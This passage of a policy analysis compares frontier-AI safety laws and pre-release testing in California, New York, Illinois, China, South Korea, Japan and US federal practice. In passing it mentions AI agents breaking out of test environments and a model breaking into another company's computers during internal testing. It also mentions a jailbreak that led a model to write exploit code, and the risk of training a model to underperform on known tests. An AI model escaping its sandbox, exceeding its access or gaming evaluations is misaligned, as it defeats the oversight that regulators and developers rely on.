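Companies have been revising their frameworks as this argument predicts. Stelling and colleagues noticed some weakened versions in 2025. In July 2026, KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain red lines. SB 53 makes such a promise riskier to leave in a framework, because a company that breaks it can no longer treat it as a mere statement of intent.

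However, this is weak evidence that the state laws caused the change. The revisions that Stelling and colleagues criticised came before SB 53 was in force. Competition could also explain the later ones, since a pause would cost a leading developer far more than $1 million whether or not its framework was legally binding. Its lawyers may worry less about the fine than about bad publicity or a private lawsuit citing the broken promise. The revisions support the more modest conclusion that SB 53 has not been enough to keep companies' promises strong.

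Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it a strong law, and there is a reasonable case for his view. The framework has to cover all ten topics, so a developer can't leave out a difficult one. The developer must also publish and justify any material change, which lets outsiders compare versions and criticise the reasons. The Seoul signatories promised to explain their changes too, but faced no penalty if they didn't. SB 53 also bans misleading statements, so a company could be liable if it tells customers it would never release a dangerous model while its framework allows it to.

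Some revisions may make frameworks stricter. In August 2026, The Next Web reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules because its agents had broken out of their test environments.

The EU code limits vagueness somewhat by requiring signatories to define measurable risk tiers. But they don't have to publish the full framework they send to the AI Office, so a company could give the office a precise framework and write a much looser one for California.

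SB 53 does more to prevent secret changes than vague promises. A developer can lawfully replace a firm promise with a weak one if it publishes the new text and gives a reason, even a poor one. New York has the most direct remedy for vagueness, since its new office could issue a rule that "in detail" means measurable thresholds. Audits in Illinois will help less with vague promises, because an auditor can hardly find a deviation from "appropriate testing". They could be more useful in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because the auditor would have to decide what the framework required and the developer would have to publish at least a summary of the findings.

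### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

Congress could preempt all three laws, meaning override them with a federal statute. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it, though this would be true under the US Constitution anyway. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, when Newsom signed the law, he presented it as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework.

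In late August 2026, The Next Web described Congress as deadlocked and the Trump administration as still trying to stop states from acting alone. The administration can't repeal a state law, so without an act of Congress it would generally have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law.

AI companies have become less hostile to state laws. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, noted that some companies that now want regulation had tried less than a year earlier to get rid of most state AI laws. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it, but it later backed the New York and Illinois laws. It now calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wants Congress to pass a law with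 mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development, and expects an opportunity in early 2027.

A federal law could weaken or strengthen developers' duties. If Congress barred states from regulating frontier models without setting standards of its own, US developers could again treat their frameworks as voluntary, apart from any duties they have in Europe. If it set mandatory standards of the kind Lehane describes, it could require particular tests or results, which no state does now.

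California and New York can let a developer meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard also requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as those the act requires.

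## Statutes in China, South Korea and Japan

The law binds developers in China, South Korea and Japan, but the consequences of ignoring it differ. China's government writes the test itself, down to the number of questions, whereas California, New York and Illinois can fine a developer for breaking rules that the developer largely wrote. A developer that ignores China's law could lose its service. South Korea requires developers of the largest models to assess the models' risks, but it can fine a developer for failing to do so only if the developer also disobeys an order. Japan's AI law has no penalties, and a developer that ignores it might only receive advice.

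### China's Interim Measures

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued rules for generative AI with six other agencies in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. The rules are legally binding on companies, although they are a regulation rather than a statute passed by the legislature.

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), as translated in AGORA, cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including companies that offer a model through a programming interface. A start-up that builds a chatbot on another company's model is therefore a provider with duties of its own. Providers are responsible for what their services generate, as "producers" of online content. If they discover users breaking the law with the service,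 they must act against those users, keep records and inform the authorities.

The duty to evaluate is in Article 17, which requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The measures don't define this phrase. It clearly covers a chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people, but probably not a program that removes background noise from recordings.

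The measures exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A company can let its own staff use a model, or sell a service only to customers abroad, without an assessment under Article 17. This exemption is clearer than the EU AI Act, since lawyers disagree about how the Act treats unreleased models, but it leaves a larger gap. If a Chinese model broke into another company's computers during an internal test, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026, the developer would not have breached the measures, though other laws could apply.

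### Filing as a form of approval

Article 17 does not explicitly require providers to file before launch. The older rules on recommendation algorithms, which it refers to, allow providers to file up to ten working days after a service starts.

In practice, the regulator treats filing as a condition for opening a chatbot to the public. Baidu, for example, opened its Ernie chatbot to everyone at the end of August 2023, after receiving official clearance. A provider submits its assessment to the regulator's provincial office, which examines it and can test the service. The national office then adds the service to a public list. This process is closer to prior approval than anything in the EU or the three US states. An application that only calls a model already on the list can go through a lighter procedure called registration.

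The Cyberspace Administration of China had counted 346 filed services by the end of March 2025. Outsiders can't tell from this count how strict the review is, because the regulator doesn't publish the assessments or a list of refusals.

Under Article 21, the authorities can punish violations under other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, which allows fines. When those laws contain no suitable penalty, they can issue a warning or order the provider to correct the problem. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they order it to suspend the service. The regulator can have other bodies take "technical measures" against services from outside mainland China that break the rules, which in practice means blocking them. Suspension could cost a company that depends on Chinese users far more than a fine under SB 53.

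China still had no comprehensive AI law in early December 2026. Its economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported that month in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. These standards are still only an intention, but they could cover internal testing, which the Interim Measures leave out.

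### The questions a Chinese chatbot must pass

The technical detail is in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, lists Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security among the organisations that drafted the standard. The catalogue entry in *Cybersecurity technology* (2025) classes it as "recommended", so it isn't binding by itself. But according to the standard's introduction, it supports filing, registration and testing, and a provider that ignored it would have to convince the regulator some other way. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar role under the AI Act.

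The standard names 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of the state, promoting terrorism, obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender or age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
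| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy, danger to health | 20 |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers, for example in medical information | 20 |

The provider prepares three banks of questions and updates each at least once a month. The main bank has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the third has at least 500 that it should answer. The third bank covers subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. Its purpose is to detect models that refuse to discuss anything sensitive.

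The provider then draws random samples from the banks. People check at least 1,000 answers from the main bank, and software such as a keyword filter checks at least 1,000. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The provider also tests the model on at least 300 questions from each of the other two banks. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The main text requires the 90% rate, while the two refusal rates appear only in an appendix of reference methods.

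Suppose a new chatbot gets these results:

| Check | Sample | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers checked by people | 1,000 | At least 900 acceptable | 930 |
| Answers checked by software | 1,000 | At least 900 acceptable | 915 |
| Questions to refuse | 300 | At least 285 refused | 288 |
| Questions to answer | 300 | At most 15 refused | 21 |

The chatbot fails because the appendix requires every result to meet its threshold, and this model refused 7% of the harmless questions. The developer might retrain it to answer more questions about Chinese history, but this could also make it refuse fewer of the questions it should refuse. It would fail that test if it lost more than three of its 288 correct refusals.

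A developer can't fix bad answers on the main test by adding a filter, because the standard applies the 90% mark to "model-generated content", which it defines as what the model produces before any other processing. The test therefore measures the model's training, including its refusal training, rather than the finished product.

The method is weak because it averages over very different risks. If only 50 of the 2,000 main questions concern the promotion of terrorism, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that answered all of these badly could still score 97.5%. It might also pass the refusal test. If 20 of the 500 questions in that bank concern terrorism, about 12 would appear in a sample of 300, and the pass mark allows 15 failures. A separate minimum score for each risk would solve this. Without one, the regulator would have to notice the pattern and rely on the general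 rule that models must refuse obviously extreme questions.

The provider also writes the test questions. Under the standard, these should be capable of making the model produce risky output, but a provider that wants to pass has little reason to look for the hardest ones. The regulator can test the model with its own questions, which is probably the best protection against a provider choosing easy ones.

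The standard also prohibits providers from training on a data source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". Article 55 of the EU AI Act and the US state laws have no comparable rule. Under the standard, providers must also have a procedure for reassessing a model after important updates.

CSET's editors question how far the stricter parts of the standard can be enforced, because competition is fierce and Chinese companies release new models quickly. Their doubt seems more justified for the rules on data and repeat assessments than for the test scores before launch, since a provider cannot launch without the regulator's cooperation.

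### South Korea's duty for the largest models

South Korea's AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to foreign companies if their activities affect the Korean market or users in Korea. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* notes that most AI businesses have few duties under it.

Article 32 is the part that resembles the EU and Californian rules. A company covered by it must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life cycle, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The life cycle includes development, so the work has to start before release.

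BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026) lists three conditions that a system must meet for the duty to apply: its training used at least 10^26 operations, it uses the most advanced AI technology, and it risks a broad and serious impact on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. The compute threshold is about the same as California's, but California doesn't add the other two conditions. These allow a developer to dispute that the duty applies even when its system passes the compute threshold. For example, a company could argue that its office assistant poses no serious risk to anyone's life or rights. To argue this honestly, it would have to assess the risks anyway, which partly defeats the purpose of the exemption.

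In August, seven months after the act took effect, the ministry was still consulting on a draft notice about how companies should carry out Article 32. BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the ministry to wait because a working group set up in March was already reviewing the act and was likely to consider whether training compute is the right criterion.

Under the draft, a customer whose "substantial" modification brings a model within Article 32 takes on the whole duty, including for training that it didn't do and can't inspect, while the original developer owes nothing. For example, a developer might train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, and a customer might then take it over the threshold by training it with another 2 × 10^25. BSA is right to object that this puts the duty on the party with the least information, but the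 case should be rare because few customers can afford that much computing power.

BSA also argues that the draft could discourage thorough assessments. The draft defines a safety incident partly as a risk that has materialised, and companies would have to report each incident within 24 hours. A company that lists fewer risks in its assessment might therefore expect to report fewer incidents. BSA has an interest in lighter rules, but its argument is plausible and resembles the complaint that SB 53 rewards vague safety frameworks. The ministry could weaken the incentive by listing risks that every company must assess, as the EU code does.

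Companies must also check in advance whether their product is "high-impact AI", which brings duties such as human oversight and a risk management plan. According to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), this category depends on use in certain fields, including health care, energy, hiring, loans and assessing school pupils. A tool built to rank job applicants would probably qualify, though a general chatbot using the same model wouldn't automatically.

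### Fines and the grace period in South Korea

The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $21,000. For a company with annual revenue of one trillion won, this is 0.003% of revenue.

The Future of Privacy Forum lists three grounds for a fine: disobeying an order from the ministry, failing to tell users that a product uses AI, and failing to appoint a domestic representative. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds refusing an inspection. Neither list includes skipping the risk assessment in Article 32. The ministry could fine a company directly for failing to tell users about AI, but for a skipped assessment it would first have to investigate, find a violation and order a correction, and could impose a fine only if the company disobeyed. A developer that released a model without an assessment and then carried one out when ordered would apparently pay no fine.

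Even these fines are on hold, for one year according to Cooley and for at least one year according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The latter says that the ministry will generally postpone investigations too, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life. For Article 32, the delay to investigations matters more than the delay to fines, because without an investigation there can be no order to disobey. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* criticises the arrangement for postponing any real consequences, and quotes official documents that compare its effect to a "regulatory moratorium".

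The criticism is fair for 2026, but the act created duties that the ministry can enforce later without new legislation. Other Korean laws may also pose a greater risk to companies. The data protection authority announced a suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in February 2025, almost a year before the AI Basic Act took effect. Losing new users would hurt most chatbot companies far more than a fine of 30 million won.

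### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and Utilization of AI-Related Technologies in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. Its main purpose is to encourage Japanese companies and researchers to develop and use AI. It sets no compute threshold, requires no tests and imposes no fines.

Article 3, which sets out the act's basic principles, states that developing or using AI for improper purposes or by inappropriate methods could encourage its use in crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. It calls for measures to keep AI on a proper course, such as making its development and use more transparent. Public authorities are responsible for adopting these measures, so a developer would not violate Article 3 by failing to check whether its chatbot could help a fraudster.

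Under Article 7, companies that develop or provide AI products or use AI in their business should try to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, and they must cooperate with the measures that national and local governments adopt. The duty to cooperate is a legal duty, worded more strictly than the "should" of the Hiroshima code, but its content depends on what the government asks for. If the government published a guideline recommending red-teaming before release, a developer that refused would arguably be failing to cooperate, but no authority could fine it under the act or stop the release.

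Articles 13 and 16 set out the government's powers. The government is to prepare guidelines in line with international norms. It also studies AI developments and analyses cases in which improper use of AI has violated people's rights. It can then give companies guidance, advice and information, and take other necessary measures. The act does not expressly mention naming companies publicly, but the power to provide information is broad enough to include a public warning about a particular service. The case analyses begin after harm has occurred, so they would rarely help stop a dangerous model before launch.

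Japan still relies on non-binding texts. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reported in September that Japan had adopted a code of principles for developers and providers of generative AI.

The Japanese act is law, but it scores low on precision and delegation in the scheme of Abbott, Keohane and colleagues. It can still influence companies. A large company that wants government contracts or good relations with its regulators has a reason to follow official advice. A small developer based abroad has much less reason to, and may also be the developer the government knows least about.

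### One chatbot, three launches

Suppose a developer with an office in each country plans to release a general-purpose chatbot to the public in all three on the same day, using a model it trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The table shows what the three laws require the developer to have ready the day before release, and the possible consequences if it has nothing ready.

| | Ready the day before | If it is missing |
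|---|---|---|
| China | Security assessment with test results, and a completed filing | The authorities can order corrections and suspend the service |
| South Korea | Notice to users that the product uses AI; a check on whether it is high-impact; a risk assessment and incident system if Article 32 applies | A fine of up to 30 million won for the missing notice; for a missing risk assessment, only after the developer disobeys an order. Both generally on hold during the grace period |
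| Japan | No particular document | Guidance or advice |

The Chinese launch will probably set the timetable, because the developer has to wait for the regulator there. Testing need not take long. The Chinese standard requires people to check at least 1,600 answers, rather than suggesting a number of days as the EU code does. At two minutes per answer, this would take about 53 hours. If the question banks already existed, three people could finish in the three days that the chatbot developer in earlier examples allowed for testing.

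The developer can't satisfy the Korean ministry by translating its Chinese assessment. A model's score for discriminatory or politically forbidden answers is little evidence of whether it could endanger lives, which is one of the main risks Article 32 covers. A Korean risk assessment would also be of little use in China, because it need not include questions on subjects the Chinese assessment covers, such as heroic martyrs.

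If the developer had trained the model with only 5 × 10^25 operations, Article 32 would not apply, and the only Korean paperwork would be the notice and the check on high-impact uses. Nothing would change in China or Japan, where the rules for chatbots don't depend on training compute.

If the model refuses 21 of the 300 harmless questions, it fails the Chinese test, and the developer has to retrain it before expecting to launch in China. The developer could still release the same version immediately in South Korea and Japan, and neither country's law would require it to disclose the result.

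## US government access to models before release

No US law requires developers to get government approval before releasing a chatbot to the public, whereas China's filing system does in practice. But in June 2026, Anthropic switched off two of its models for 18 days in response to a letter from the Commerce Department.

Before a model is released, a government can have a chance to test it, a right to be told what the developer's own tests found, and a power to stop the release. Each can exist without the others. For example, officials may be able to test a model but unable to do anything about a bad result, or they may have to rely on someone else's evidence when deciding whether to stop a release. The US federal government has had all three at some point since 2023, each from a different source.

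### The reporting duty of 2023

Section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies developing the most powerful models to send the government information "on an ongoing basis", including the results of their red-teaming. The order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations, which California later used too. It gave no official the power to block a model, regardless of test results.

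The duty was binding, though its legal basis was open to question. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The complaint in Americans for Prosperity's *AFPF v. Dept of Commerce* (2024) explains that a conservative foundation asked the Commerce Department for records showing what statute allowed it to demand such reports, then sued to get the records. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Repealing a statute would have required a vote in Congress.

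### Testing by agreement

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed by contract to give a government institute within NIST, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to their major new models for testing before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results. The UK's AI Security Institute also relies on developers' cooperation to test models before release.

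The agreements outlasted Biden's order, perhaps because they suited both sides. Government testers may know classified facts about weapons or cyberattacks that a company's staff don't, and the company gets their findings while keeping control of the release. The public benefits less from the agreements. Miller (2026), in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, reports that the National Cyber Director told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. If so, outsiders have to rely on what the developer chooses to put in its system card.

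### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a new order on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to set up a system for testing models before release. (Section 4 concerns the prosecution of criminals who use AI.)

The agencies had to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose a threshold on it. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models qualify. The designation depends only on cyber capabilities, not on training compute or other dangers, so a model that could help make a nerve agent but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

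The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet a secret threshold. The order partly deals with this by letting developers ask about a model during development.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order sets no minimum period. The government and the developer choose the partners together, and the partners can use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. The order does not say how long they should have the model before everyone else does, although news reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release. According to Mondaq, the administration had earlier considered a 90-day review.

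Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But section 5 preserves any authority agencies already have by law. Together, these clauses mean the order neither creates nor removes any power to stop a release.

The framework also does little to address models that developers never plan to release. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, wants developers to disclose any system above the threshold, whatever its stage of development. Such disclosure would have been relevant to the Hugging Face break-in.

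### The unpublished framework

On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI went to Washington the next day to discuss it. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

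Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (2026) reported that the framework leaves out open models. The exemption is surprising on safety grounds, since nobody can recall a model's weights after publication. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported the same day that the administration might extend the framework to them.

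More is known about the paperwork because of a lawsuit. The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides struck an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents. On 30 October it sent an index of 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes what the index lists:

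- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government identified as the record on the framework's legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in total, naming the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release

The messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was clearing partners five weeks before it finished the framework. The index does not show which companies take part, what they must do, or what happens after a bad test result.

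The government's main argument for withholding the framework is that disclosure could gravely damage national security. That is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them and an attacker could learn which skills worry the NSA. It is harder to see what an enemy would gain from knowing how many days' notice companies give. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, accepts that the benchmark may need to be classified but told The Daily Signal there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". More than two dozen organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a compromise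 of keeping the tests secret but publishing a threshold, so that developers know whether the government will review their models.

Protect Democracy also objects in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the process has no legal authority "of any kind". An agency needs little authority to accept a model that a company offers voluntarily, so this objection is only as strong as the case that the framework is not really voluntary.

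### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the US government, the UK institute, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. According to the company, none of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

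Researchers at Amazon found that, with the right prompts, Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, recounts Politico's report that officials asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

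At 5:21pm on 12 June Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter, a Commerce Department notice that a single company needs a licence for particular exports. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, even one of its own employees in the United States. The company could not immediately check its users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone. A developer that already knew its users' nationalities could have kept serving Americans.

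Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the Commerce Department's action as the first known use of its kind of US export controls. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other applies when an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

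Both were legally doubtful. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred, and people use Fable remotely. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked this power. Mayer Brown also finds no precedent for using a rule about particular countries' intelligence services to cover all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, but the case may be largely moot because the controls have ended.

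Anthropic and the government also disagreed about the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If this is right, the letter kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published evidence to check it against.

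### How the controls ended

On 26 June the department sent a second letter allowing selected partners (more than 100 US companies and agencies) and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5 therefore returned before Fable even though it had fewer safeguards, which makes sense if officials cared most about who was using it. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

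Neither side has published a list of conditions. A group of senators complained that the negotiations had taken place out of public view (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The best evidence of the terms is Anthropic's account of what it did. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

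Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release
- quick notice of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the industry

The company describes the list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so it is unclear how much of it was a condition for lifting the controls. The promise of early access is broader in scope than Executive Order 14409, covering all areas relevant to national security and not just hacking.

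### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, the day of the second letter to Anthropic. Instead, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was "at the request of the US government" and called it "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI opened the model to everyone the next day, 13 days later than planned.

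No public order required this delay. In July Google also gave the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, apparently without a dispute.

| Source | Chance to test | Right to be told | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 to January 2025 | No | Yes, including red-teaming results | No |
| Testing agreements, from 2024 | Yes, with the developer's consent | As the agreement provides | No |
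| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Yes, with the developer's consent | No | No |
| Export-control letter, June 2026 | No | No | Yes, over use by foreign nationals |

### Whether this is licensing in practice

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written by Adam Conner for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the most detailed case for the claim in its title, though Conner notes that people across the political spectrum use the same label. He argues that the administration now determines what standards frontier models must meet, who gets early access and when companies may release them, and that its treatment of Anthropic threatens any company that refuses to go along.

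The claim about standards has the least support. The classified benchmark determines which models the framework covers, but nothing public shows that a covered model must then meet any standard. Anthropic improved Fable's safeguards before the controls ended, but that was a fix to one model after one report. The seven pages that the government has withheld may contain such a standard.

Conner's argument about early access is better supported. The 28 messages show officials clearing partners over nearly three months, and the letter of 26 June did the same with legal force. The government says it derived the names from customer lists that companies submitted, so it may mostly have approved the companies' own choices. But officials who approve a list can also remove names from it. Conner's article gives the example of an administration that lets one political party, but not the other, use a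 new model before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders could not tell because the names are secret.

The government affected the timing of two releases, those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but two cases in one month do not establish a regular practice. Both came before the framework was complete, and OpenAI described its limited launch as a short-term step while it and the government worked out a repeatable process. That process could be less demanding than what happened in June, or it could make such delays routine.

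Anthropic had let the government test Fable before launch. A jailbreak was found after release, and the letter followed Anthropic's reported refusal to withdraw the model. The episode shows that cooperating with the testers does not protect a company from a later order, but it leaves open what would happen to a company that declined to give access under the framework.

The first argument against Conner comes from the order's text, which gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* reports that the White House said it was not conducting oversight of AI models and called such oversight "government overreach". A developer that ignores the framework commits no offence, whereas releasing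 a product without permission is an offence under an ordinary licensing law. If the press reports are right, the framework does not cover developers that publish their models' weights.

The Anthropic letter did not legally contradict the order, because section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and the Commerce Department used older export laws. Conner calls the letter a "stark contradiction" of the order, but he concedes in his article that the action may have been legitimate. The senators who criticised the action also accept in their letter that the administration may have been responding to real security concerns (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

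"Licensing" was literally correct for the 18 days in June when Anthropic needed a licence to let foreigners use its models. "Informal approval" is a fair description of what happened with GPT-5.6. The evidence does not establish that the US has treated every frontier model this way since August. That claim would be much stronger if a developer released a covered model without taking part and then received a letter of its own.

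### When refusing a request may bring an order

Suppose the NSA asks a developer for 30 days with a new model, and the developer wants to launch sooner. The order sets no penalty for refusing. But the developer knows about the letter to Anthropic and has no assurance that the same thing won't happen again.

A government request is not coercive merely because the government could follow it with an order. A fire inspector who asks a restaurant owner to clear a blocked exit before he has to close the restaurant is offering an easier way to do what the law already requires, and he would close any other restaurant with the same blocked exit. It would be different if he closed restaurants because their owners had annoyed him. A reasonable test is therefore whether the government would issue the same order, on the same facts, to a company that had agreed to everything else it asked for.

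Anthropic's case is hard to judge by this test. If weaker models already on the market could do the same things, the jailbreak alone does not explain why only Anthropic received a letter. According to Bove, the company was already in a dispute with the Defense Department, which had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to allow certain military uses of its models. But officials may have acted quickly on an alarming report about the most capable hacking model available. The secrecy that protects their sources also makes it impossible to rule out that the dispute motivated the letter.

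OpenAI's consent is even weaker evidence. Companies sometimes restrict models without any pressure, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. A company might also accept a 13-day delay under threat of an order it thought illegal, because a lawsuit could easily take longer than the delay.

*A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, from the newsletter hightechir, argues that the framework's incentives could make it mandatory. The benchmark is classified, so a developer has to approach the government to learn whether its model is covered, and a say in choosing the trusted partners is commercially valuable. The article also says the framework could become irrelevant if nothing forces companies to use it. These incentives are a weaker objection than the threat of an order, since a developer that turns down a benefit is no worse off than before the framework existed.

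US courts distinguish persuasion from coercion in free speech cases. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may urge private companies to act but may not threaten legal action to get them to suppress speech. Courts have not settled how far releasing an AI model counts as speech, so a developer could not be confident of winning on free speech grounds.

On the evidence so far, participation is voluntary only in the narrow sense that a frontier developer can refuse without breaking the order, because the developer does not know what consequences refusal would have. Anthropic and Conner want much the same remedy, a statute that lets the government block or restrict a dangerous model. Anthropic wants the process to be transparent and "grounded in technical facts", and Conner would add mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Such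 a statute would give the government more formal power over releases than it has now, but a developer that refused would know what order the government could issue in response and how to challenge it.

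## Evaluating whether a model helps people commit crimes

The classified US benchmark measures only the help a model could give criminals with hacking. People could also use a model to develop a weapon, defraud pensioners, blackmail a company or make sexual images of children. Most duties to test before release cover only some of these crimes, often because of a few words in a definition.

### How the instruments describe crime

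The Hiroshima code has the broadest wording. Developers should not build or release AI in ways that "promote criminal misuse", which could mean any crime. But a chatbot can help a burglar without promoting burglary. For terrorism, the G7 uses "facilitate" in the same sentence, which normally means making something easier. On a strict reading, developers should not build or release a model that makes terrorism easier, but for other crimes the code covers only something closer to encouragement, such as advertising a chatbot for writing scam emails. The drafters may not have intended this difference.

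The seven risks that the G7 wants testers to consider don't include crime in general. Under Action 2, developers should also look for "patterns of misuse" after release, which partly makes up for this. Looking for patterns suits fraud well, because ten thousand requests from one account for a letter from a bank look suspicious even though a single request looks harmless.

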